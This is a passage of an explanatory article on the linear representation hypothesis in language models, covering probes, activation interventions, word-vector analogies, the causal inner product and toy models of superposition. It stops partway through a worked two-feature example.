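# Linear representations of concepts and truth in language models

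## Activations, directions and probes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Between input and output, the network represents the text as lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have found that many properties of the text (what language it is in, what place it mentions, perhaps whether a statement in it is true) seem to correspond to directions in the space of those lists. Where this holds, a weighted sum of the numbers recovers the property, and adding a fixed list of numbers changes it. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks store what they compute in this way.

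### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The embedding step then looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part has several "heads" that copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability, without specifying which properties of the text the network should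 track.

The list of numbers at one layer and one position is an activation vector. Most of the activation vectors discussed below come from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. With $x^l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, one layer does this:

$$x^{l}_{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_h \text{Att}_h(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l}_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l}_{\text{mid}})$$

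The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that layers use to pass information to one another and that does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

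Since the stream is a sum, any weighted sum of its entries splits into one contribution from each component, so a researcher who has found a meaningful direction can trace which parts of the network wrote to it. *A Mathematical Framework* points out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no reason to expect an individual entry, such as number 217, to mean anything by itself, and researchers look for directions instead.

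Layers read from the stream and write to it through linear maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix. An MLP also applies a nonlinear function to each number separately between its two matrix multiplications. Without this function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. The simplest common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves 3 as 3 and turns −2 into 0. A unit with a ReLU outputs 0 until its weighted input passes a threshold, which lets a network compute functions that no single weighted sum could.

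### Directions in numbers

Suppose a toy model has activation vectors of just two numbers and marks French text along the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. A French sentence produces the activation $(3, 1)$. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, here $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. Because $d$ has length 1, this is also the projection of the activation onto $d$, meaning how far the activation reaches along that direction. (For a direction of any other length, the projection is the dot product divided by the length.) An English sentence produces $(2, -1)$, with a projection of $2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The rule "French if the projection is above 1.5" classifies both sentences correctly and is a linear probe. In a real model, the researcher does not know $d$ beforehand and has to fit the weights (here 0.6 and 0.8) to labelled examples.

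Adding $2d = (1.2, 1.6)$ to the English activation gives $(3.2, 0.6)$, whose projection onto $d$ is 2.4, well past the threshold. A later layer that responds to French along $d$ will respond as though the sentence were French. The projection onto the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ stays at 2.2, so whatever the model represents along that direction is unchanged. A property represented along $(1, 0)$ is affected, because that direction is not perpendicular to $d$, and the projection onto it rises from 2 to 3.2.

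### Word vectors and "king − man + woman"

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple networks to predict words from their neighbours, which gave them one vector per word. They then answered analogy questions by adding and subtracting these vectors. To find the word that relates to *small* as *biggest* relates to *big*, they computed *biggest* − *big* + *small* and searched for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. The best-known example, in which *king* − *man* + *woman* lands nearest to *queen*, comes from a paper by Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig, which people also credit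 with the linear representation hypothesis.

The test had 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. Only the exact expected word counted as correct, so synonyms were marked wrong. With 640-dimensional vectors, the new method that did better on meaning scored 55% on the meaning questions and 59% on the grammar questions, compared with 9% and 36% for vectors from an older recurrent network.

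A correct answer doesn't necessarily show that the vectors contain a consistent "superlative" direction, because the search excludes the words in the question. If *biggest* and *big* have nearly the same vector, subtracting *big* from *biggest* leaves almost nothing, and adding *small* gives a vector close to *small* itself. Since *small* is excluded, the search returns its nearest neighbour, which may well be *smallest*.

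Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, took the arithmetic apart. Write the question as "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?", and give all word vectors length 1. The length of $b - a + a^*$ is the same for every candidate answer, so it has no effect on the ranking, and the search comes down to finding the word $b^*$ that maximises

$$\cos(b^*, b) - \cos(b^*, a) + \cos(b^*, a^*).$$

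*Queen* scores highest because it is similar to *king* and *woman* and not to *man*. This doesn't require the step from *man* to *woman* to be parallel to the step from *king* to *queen*. The sum can also give the wrong answer. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" it returns Mosul instead of Iraq, because Mosul's greater similarity to Baghdad (0.755, against 0.631 for Iraq) outweighs the small difference between the two in similarity to England.

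Levy and Goldberg also tried a test that asks only that $b^* - b$ point the same way as $a^* - a$. Accuracy fell from 54% to 9% on one large set of questions and from 63% to 15% on the other. Direction alone found feminine words for *king*, but not necessarily royal ones. But direction did better than the sum, 45% against 38%, when the test supplied a short list of plausible candidates. So the directions exist, but they are too weak to pick one word out of a whole vocabulary.

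They also found that the regularities were already in the text and that the neural networks preserved them. They built vectors without a neural network by recording how much more often than chance each word occurs near each other word. With an improved scoring rule that multiplies the similarities instead of adding them, these vectors scored 57% and 68%, compared with 59% and 67% for the neural vectors. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, later replaced the analogy test with two separate measures, one for whether the offsets of a relation point in similar directions and one for whether correctly matched pairs share a regular transformation. They concluded that the standard test is flawed but that several popular sets of word vectors do encode linguistic regularities. The equation "king − man + woman" therefore seems to be weaker evidence than its fame suggests,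 since it mixes direction with plain similarity, but the regularities it was used to illustrate seem to be real.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A word vector is fixed. *Bank* has the same one beside a river and on a high street. The activation vectors of a transformer depend on all the text so far, so they can carry properties of a whole sentence, or of a whole game. The usual instrument for finding such properties is the probe, a small classifier or regression that takes activations as input and predicts the property from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version as a general tool, working on networks that classify images. They attached a probe to every layer,

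$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

where $h_k$ is the activation at layer $k$, and fitted the weights $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples. The network itself stayed frozen. They compared the probes to thermometers, which measure the temperature at many places at once without disturbing it.

On ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% after the last block, with a drop at almost every block. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that a layer cannot add information about the image that its input lacked, but a layer can put that information in a more usable format. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file shown as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn a person of the danger. A linear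 probe thus measures how accessible a property is to one weighted sum, which is a much stricter test than whether the information exists at all. It is also the relevant test for a network, since each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input.

A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own, for example $\text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$. It can find properties that a linear probe misses, but a more powerful probe's accuracy is generally weaker evidence about the network, because the probe may compute the property itself. Suppose that a model stores two facts in two dimensions, $x_1 = 1$ if the text is a question and $x_2 = 1$ if it mentions money, and that a researcher probes for "exactly one of the two". The positive cases are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the negative ones are at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and no straight line separates them. A probe with two ReLU units can compute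 $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 for the positive cases and 0 for the others. The probe would then succeed even though the model may never have combined the two facts.

The standard baseline for a linear probe is the same probe fitted to a network with random weights. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error fell from 8% on the raw images to 2% after the images passed through an untrained network. Random layers scramble their input, but they keep much of the information and make some of it easier for a linear probe to use. Only the improvement over the untrained network is evidence of what training added. A probe with very many inputs can also memorise its examples, so researchers test probes on data not used to fit them.

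A probe's failure is also ambiguous. The model may not represent the property along a direction, or the researcher may have probed for the wrong property when a closely related one would have worked.

### From presence to use

A probe tests whether there is "any information" about some factor in a given part of the model, as Alain and Bengio put it, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. In a transformer, whatever enters the residual stream stays there until something cancels it, so a probe at layer 20 may detect a property that came from the embedding and that no layer has used since. For this reason, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) calls probing "correlational, not causal", a criticism taken from the computational linguist Yonatan Belinkov.

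Researchers can intervene on a model's activations to test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. They change the activations partway through a run so that the probe gives a different value, then check whether the model's output changes to match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with Othello-GPT, a small transformer they had trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as black instead of white, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should be added to or removed from the predictions. As a baseline, they scored the unedited predictions against the altered board.

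Li and colleagues edited the activation by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step until the probe's output changed, which works for any probe. If the probe is linear, a single addition is enough, $x' = x + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, as with the French direction above. With either method, editing a single layer may have little effect, because later layers can still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit. Both Othello studies therefore intervened at several consecutive layers.

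A successful intervention is much better evidence than a successful probe that the network uses a direction, because it shows that the rest of the network responds when the activation changes along that direction. However, the network may also rely on other directions, and a large enough change may produce an activation that no ordinary input would. Adding a random vector of the same length is a useful check. If the output changes just as much, the effect is not specific to the chosen direction.

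### Three works and their ambiguous citations

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the case for features as directions and uses very small ReLU networks trained on artificial data to show that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions. Li and colleagues found a nonlinear representation of the board state inside Othello-GPT. Their linear probes did badly, although people often cite the paper as evidence for linear representations. The following year, Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation in the same model by probing for whether each disc belonged to the player to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

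The usual short citations for these papers are ambiguous. In discussions of linear representations, "Elhage et al. 2022" usually means *Toy Models of Superposition*, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues also published *Softmax Linear Units* in June 2022, about a change to the MLP that makes more of its individual neurons interpretable. "Nanda et al. 2023" means the Othello reanalysis here, but elsewhere it often means *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). That paper explains how small transformers learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and why their accuracy on unseen sums jumps long after they have memorised the training examples. Both *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, and the Othello reanalysis itself use the citation for the grokking paper. The first Othello paper came out as a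 preprint in 2022 and at a conference in 2023, so some authors date it 2023, which makes it easy to confuse with *Inference-Time Intervention*, a 2023 paper with the same first author about getting truthful answers from a language model.

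## What it means for a feature to be a direction

The French direction in the toy example above is a claim about one property. Elhage and colleagues state a claim about the whole activation vector. They call a representation linear if every feature $i$ has its own fixed direction $W_i$, and if an input whose features have the values $x_1, x_2, \dots$ produces the activation

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots = \sum_i x_i W_i.$$

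Suppose "French" has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "is a question" has the direction $(1, 0)$. A text with the value 2 for "French" and 1 for "is a question" produces $(1.2, 1.6) + (1, 0) = (2.2, 1.6)$. The "French" contribution is $(1.2, 1.6)$ whether or not the text is a question, and doubling the "French" value doubles that contribution.

Under the hypothesis, a network stores features linearly, meaning that its activations are a linear function of the feature values, but the features themselves are almost always nonlinear functions of the input. For example, no weighted sum over the words of a sentence could determine whether the sentence is sarcastic, and a network may need many layers to work it out.

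In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also found that the name's meaning often differs between these papers.

### Four properties, from loosest to strictest

Elhage and colleagues rank the properties one might want a representation to have from least to most strict. The least strict is decomposability, which means that one can describe an activation in terms of features whose meaning doesn't depend on the values of other features. Without it, interpretability would be close to hopeless, since just 20 yes/no features have over a million combinations.

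A representation can be decomposable without being linear, because linearity also requires each feature to have a direction. For example, a model could record how many people a text mentions, from zero to three, at the corners of a square: $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$. The count is easy to read from these two coordinates, whatever the rest of the vector contains. But going from zero people to one moves the activation up, from one to two right, and from two to three down, so there is no "more people" direction.

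The next property is the absence of superposition, which means that $W^\top W$, the matrix of dot products between the directions, is invertible. Here $W$ is the matrix with the directions as its columns. $W^\top W$ is invertible when no direction is a weighted sum of the others. This is impossible with more features than dimensions, and the next section explains how a network can cope with that case. The directions don't have to be perpendicular. In the French example they aren't, and weighted sums of the coordinates of $h = (2.2, 1.6)$ still recover both feature values exactly: $1.25\,h_2 = 2$ for French and $h_1 - 0.75\,h_2 = 1$ for question. Projecting $h$ onto the French direction itself gives 2.6 instead of 2, because the question feature adds 0.6. So the best vector for reading a feature may differ from the vector that the network adds to store it.

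The strictest property is alignment with neurons, where each $W_i$ has a single nonzero entry and every feature has a neuron to itself. This only makes sense where the individual entries are special, which the paper calls having a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one can rotate it without changing what the model does. Inside an MLP, rotation can change the result because the ReLU acts on each entry separately. For example, the ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, we get about $(1.41, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1, -1)$. This dependence on the axes can encourage features to line up with them, although they often don't.

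Elhage and colleagues expect decomposability and linearity to be widespread, and the two stricter properties to hold only sometimes.

### What counts as a feature

All of this depends on having a list of features, but Elhage and colleagues don't claim to have a satisfactory definition of a feature. The broadest of the three definitions they consider counts any function of the input. Under that definition, "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat", although only "cat" seems to be a basic unit that different networks repeatedly learn.

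A narrower definition admits only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network uses but we haven't discovered. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on some chemical structure that no chemist has described, that structure would not count as a feature.

"Toy Models of Superposition" uses a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition allows for unfamiliar features and excludes arbitrary mixtures, but the paper admits that it is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, since the larger network usually doesn't exist. And it comes close to assuming the linear representation hypothesis, because a dedicated neuron is already a direction.

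### Three reasons to expect directions

One reason Elhage and colleagues give is that directions are what simple layers naturally produce. A neuron compares its input with a template, its weights, and fires more strongly the better the match. The MLP then writes each neuron's output along a fixed vector. With $u_j$ and $b_j$ for the input weights and bias of neuron $j$, and $v_j$ for its output weights,

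$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \text{ReLU}(u_j \cdot x + b_j)\, v_j$$

(leaving out a constant). This has the same form as $\sum_i x_i W_i$, so if each neuron computes one feature, the output represents features linearly. But the formula holds for every MLP, whatever its neurons compute, and shows only that the output is linear in the neurons' activations. Many neurons in language models respond to mixtures of unrelated things, and for those neurons the formula doesn't show that features are represented linearly.

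Directions are also easy for the next layer to use. A neuron can pick out a feature stored along a direction with one weighted sum, while a feature stored another way needs at least one extra layer of decoding. This seems to me the best of the three arguments, but it shows only that other encodings need extra computation, which may be worthwhile.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a network with several layers can build and read nonlinear representations, but they rely on the intuition that this is generally inefficient. Recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a single vector as they go, also consist mostly of weighted sums. Yet Lee and colleagues cite a case in which such networks stored a token's position nonlinearly.

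The remaining argument is that directions generalise efficiently. With ten yes/no features, a network that treats every combination separately has 1,024 cases to learn. A network with ten directions can learn once how French affects the next word, then apply this to French questions about chemistry that it has never seen. This helps if a feature has roughly the same effect in every combination, but much less if features change each other's effects, as when "not" reverses the sentiment of what follows. Training also won't necessarily find a format that generalises well.

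### How next-token training could produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies training directly in a simplified mathematical model. In this model, a list of yes/no concepts determines the next token. For example, royal and male gives *king*, and royal and female gives *queen*. The context fixes some concepts and leaves others open, as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. Each context has a vector $f$ and each token has a vector $g$, and a softmax over the dot products $f \cdot g$ gives the next-token probabilities, as in the last step of a transformer. A concept is linear in the token vectors if switching it moves $g$ in the same direction regardless of the other concepts.

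One of their theorems covers contexts that leave the concept open. In a softmax, the log of the ratio between two probabilities is a difference of dot products, so

$$\log \frac{P(\textit{queen})}{P(\textit{king})} = f \cdot (g_{\textit{queen}} - g_{\textit{king}}).$$

Suppose these log-odds are the same for every pair of words that differ only in gender, and in every context that doesn't determine gender. Then the step from *king* to *queen* and the step from *man* to *woman* have the same dot product with all of these context vectors, so the two steps can differ only in components orthogonal to all of them.

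The condition holds when concepts are independent of each other in the training text, but real contexts often shift the odds. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) makes part of the condition more plausible. It proves that in linear models with fixed context vectors, gradient descent matches the score differences between possible next tokens to their true log-odds, within the subspace that the data determine. The true log-odds would still have to be constant. Also, if a concept is present exactly half the time, its log-odds are zero, so the detectable part of every step is zero and the theorem is vacuous.

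The main result of Jiang and colleagues uses contexts that settle the concept and doesn't need constant log-odds. If the context makes clear that the ruler is a woman, the probability of *king* should be zero. A softmax never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the score of *queen* further above that of *king*, and does the reverse in contexts about a man. For every pair of words, training must give the step a large positive dot product with one context vector and a large negative one with the other. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on such a problem converges to the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin, so the steps for all pairs become parallel as training continues. If the context vectors are trained too, and start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between them ends up pointing in the same direction as the steps.

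The proofs cover only a simplified form of this part of the training loss. Simulations of the fuller model, with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, gave average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more between the steps for the same concept. These simulations used one adjustable vector per context and per token instead of a transformer, so the arguments about layers don't seem necessary to explain linearity at the output. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem consistent with this: under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that assign the same probabilities to text or in none of them.

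Jiang and colleagues found weaker evidence in a real model, Meta's LLaMA-2. They compared the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences with the directions of 27 concepts in the token vectors. Matching concepts aligned better than others, but less closely than in the simulations. The theory also applies only to the last layer, just before the unembedding. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that several known nonlinear representations come from the last layer. They regard this mismatch as an open problem.

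### Three senses of "linear"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separated three claims that researchers were making under the same name. The subspace claim is that the vectors from *man* to *woman*, from *king* to *queen*, and between other such pairs are all parallel. The measurement claim is that a linear probe can detect the concept. The intervention claim is that adding a fixed vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

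These claims do not imply one another. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of image models, notes that a linear classifier can separate two classes even if no consistent direction leads from one to the other. Conversely, features can add up without being linearly readable. If $a$ and $b$ are digits, the number $10a + b$ is a sum of feature values times fixed "directions", 10 and 1, but multiplying that number by a fixed weight cannot recover $b$.

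Park and colleagues connect the three claims at the last layer. Write $\lambda$ for the context vector and $\gamma(y)$ for the vector of token $y$. If the steps for a concept $W$ all point along $\bar\gamma_W$, then

$$\log \frac{P(\textit{queen})}{P(\textit{king})} = \lambda \cdot (\gamma(\textit{queen}) - \gamma(\textit{king})) = \alpha\, \lambda \cdot \bar\gamma_W,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the pair. So the subspace direction is automatically a probe for the model's choice between the two words. It also has an advantage over a probe fitted to examples. If most of the French texts in a dataset were about men, a fitted gender probe might learn to rely on language as well, while $\bar\gamma_W$ would not.

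Intervening to change a concept $W$ without changing another concept $Z$ requires a second vector, $\bar\lambda_W$, that satisfies $\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_W > 0$ and $\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_Z = 0$. These conditions should hold for every $Z$ that is "causally separable" from $W$, meaning that the two can vary freely. Gender and language are causally separable because every combination is possible (*king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*), but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

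### The causal inner product

Training doesn't determine the angle between two concept directions, so checking whether they are perpendicular doesn't reliably test whether the concepts are unrelated. Multiplying all token vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and all context vectors by $A^{-\top}$, the transpose of its inverse, preserves every dot product between a context and a token, and therefore every probability, but it can change these angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds that probes and steering vectors change in different ways under such a transformation. Treating them as the same kind of object requires choosing an inner product, the rule for multiplying vectors that defines lengths and angles.

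Park and colleagues choose one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. They assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept tells us nothing about its value for a separable one. A suitable inner product is then

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v,$$

where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. They call this the causal inner product. It also joins the two kinds of vector, since $\bar\lambda_W = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \bar\gamma_W$ turns a direction for reading into one for steering. The choice isn't unique. Their assumptions leave one free parameter per dimension, and they set all of these to 1 without a principle that favours this.

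A vocabulary of four words in two dimensions shows how the ordinary and causal products can disagree. Let *king* be $(-2, -1)$, *queen* $(0, -1)$, *roi* $(0, 1)$ and *reine* $(2, 1)$. The gender step is $(2, 0)$ in both languages, and the language step is $(2, 2)$ for both genders. Their ordinary dot product is 4 and the angle between them is 45 degrees, so gender and language look related. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

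$$\text{Cov}(\gamma) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the language step by the inverse gives $(0, 2)$, whose dot product with the gender step is 0, so the two concepts are perpendicular under the causal inner product.

The difference matters for steering. Adding $(1, 0)$, which points along the gender step, to a context vector raises the log-odds of *queen* over *king* by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. It raises the odds of *roi* over *king* by the same factor, so the model also shifts towards French. The causal recipe gives the direction $(1, -1)$, which has the same effect on gender when added but no effect on language.

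### What the LLaMA-2 experiments found

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, whose token vectors have 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, each with 4 to 63 word pairs, including verb forms, country-to-capital, male-to-female and four language pairs. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the step between the two words in the left-out pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, these steps aligned with the direction much better than steps between random words did. The exception was thing-to-part, as in *bus* and *seats*.

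The directions also worked outside the word lists. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, but the male-to-female direction did not. The interventions used contexts such as "Long live the", where the model's most likely next word was *king*. Adding the male-to-female steering vector at a strength of 0.2 made *queen* the most likely word, and at 0.4 *king* was no longer in the top five. The vector hardly changed the odds of *King* over *king*, which differ only in capitalisation.

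Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but related ones, such as the verb forms, were not. The ordinary dot product also worked surprisingly well, but it wrongly showed frequent-to-infrequent as related to many concepts separable from it, and it did not show the link between English-to-French and the other language pairs that involve French. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, only the causal inner product still reflected meaning.

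The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2024 critique by Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and Nandi, argues that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Lee and colleagues add that rescaling by the covariance can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even if the concepts aren't separable. The closeness of related concepts is better evidence, and the interventions are stronger still because they test what the model does.

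The word-pair method is also limited because many concepts have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends it to features such as whether a word is about an animal.

### What would count against the hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues remark that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". The model that represents counts of people as the corners of a square has no direction for the count. But the first entry is 1 exactly when the text mentions two or three people, and the second is 1 exactly when it mentions one or two. If we take those two properties as the features, the same activations are linear. Similarly, Othello-GPT's representation of the board is linear if the features are "mine or yours" rather than "black or white".

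If any function of the input can be a feature, the hypothesis is empty, because each entry of the activation vector is then a feature and every network is linear in those entries. The word "direction" can also be read more or less strictly. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn clarified in 2024 that "linear" means that features add and scale, and that a feature may take up several dimensions. Days of the week arranged on a circle are evidence against the claim that every feature has a single direction, but not necessarily against this broader version of the hypothesis.

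Lee and colleagues take up a distinction by Lewis Smith between a strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, and a weak one, that some are. Circular features are evidence against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because one can always reply that a counterexample wasn't among the "some". Their remedy is to fix the model, the place in the model, the feature $y(x)$ and the distribution of inputs $D$ in advance, along with a measure of error $\ell$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The model represents the feature linearly at that place if some weights $W$ and $b$ achieve

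$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell\left(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

Whether the model uses the feature is a separate claim, which needs an intervention.

This replaces one vague question with many that can be answered, though the usual comparison with an untrained network is still necessary. The definition also considers one feature at a time, whereas the original claim was about a sum. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) keeps the sum. For a chosen list of properties $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_d$, it requires that $h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$ across the data. One could test this by estimating a French direction from statements and a question direction from English text, then using the two to predict the activations for French questions. If the predictions are wrong, the contributions are not additive, even if a probe for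 each property works perfectly.

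## How a model can store more features than it has dimensions

When a model has more features than dimensions, the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. Reading one feature therefore also picks up part of the others, as when the question feature added 0.6 to the French projection in the previous section. This false signal is called interference, and storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The interference can be small in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions (those where every pair has a cosine similarity below some small fixed limit) can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

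Language models also seem to need more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that these models store information about people so obscure that they presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A feature this rare hardly ever occurs with any particular other feature, so an overlap between the two does little harm. To find out whether training produces superposition, the researchers studied networks small enough to inspect completely.

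### The toy model

The network's task is to compress a list of numbers and then reconstruct it. The input $x$ has $n$ entries, each standing for one feature. An entry is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model turns the $n$ entries into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

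As before, column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The model reads the feature back by taking the dot product of $h$ with this same direction, adding a bias $b_i$ and applying the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The baseline is the same model without the ReLU, which makes it linear. An advantage of artificial data is that its true features are known, unlike those of a language model.

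With 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions, the linear model always gave each of the five most important features its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and ignored the remaining fifteen. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always present. As sparsity increased, the less important features began to share dimensions, and at high sparsity all the features did. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

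The change is easiest to picture with five features in two dimensions. When the features are always present, the model stores two of them at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it stores four as two antipodal pairs, with one direction in each pair the negative of the other. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

### Feature benefit and interference

The linear model's behaviour follows from its loss. Leaving out the bias, its error on feature $j$ is

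$$x_j - x'_j = (1 - \|W_j\|^2)\,x_j - \sum_{i \neq j} (W_j \cdot W_i)\,x_i.$$

Suppose, as in earlier work on linear networks, that the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Squaring the error and averaging over inputs then removes the products of different features, which leaves

$$L = \sum_j I_j (1 - \|W_j\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first sum "feature benefit" because the model reduces it by representing more features. The second sum, interference, is zero only if the directions are perpendicular.

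In a linear model, the benefit of an extra feature never exceeds the interference. Take two equally important features in one dimension, where the "directions" are just two numbers, $a$ and $c$. The loss is

$$(1-a^2)^2 + (1-c^2)^2 + 2a^2c^2 = 1 + (1 - a^2 - c^2)^2.$$

This loss is at least 1, which is the loss from storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other. Storing both at full strength, with $a = 1$ and $c = -1$, gives a loss of 2.

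For the ReLU model, it helps to group inputs by how many features are present. With $L_k$ for the contribution of inputs with exactly $k$ features present,

$$L = S^n L_0 + (1-S)S^{n-1} L_1 + (1-S)^2 S^{n-2} L_2 + \dots$$

When features are very sparse, the first two terms dominate. $L_0$ only penalises positive biases, since the right output for an empty input is zero. If the one feature present has the value 1, $L_1$ becomes

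$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2.$$

The second sum is interference again, but now inside a ReLU. If feature $i$ is present and $W_j \cdot W_i$ is negative, the model computes a negative number for the absent feature $j$, and the ReLU turns it into 0, the correct value. Negative interference therefore causes no error when only one feature is present. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference. A bias of −0.2 removes an overlap of 0.2, but it also lowers the output for feature $j$ when that feature is present, unless $W_j$ becomes longer to compensate.

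### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows how rare features must be for superposition to help. (The arithmetic here is not from the paper, which gives its own calculations in a separate notebook.) The two features are equally important, and each is independently present with probability $p = 1 - S$. When a feature is present, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias, the model stores $h = x_1 - x_2$ and outputs $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

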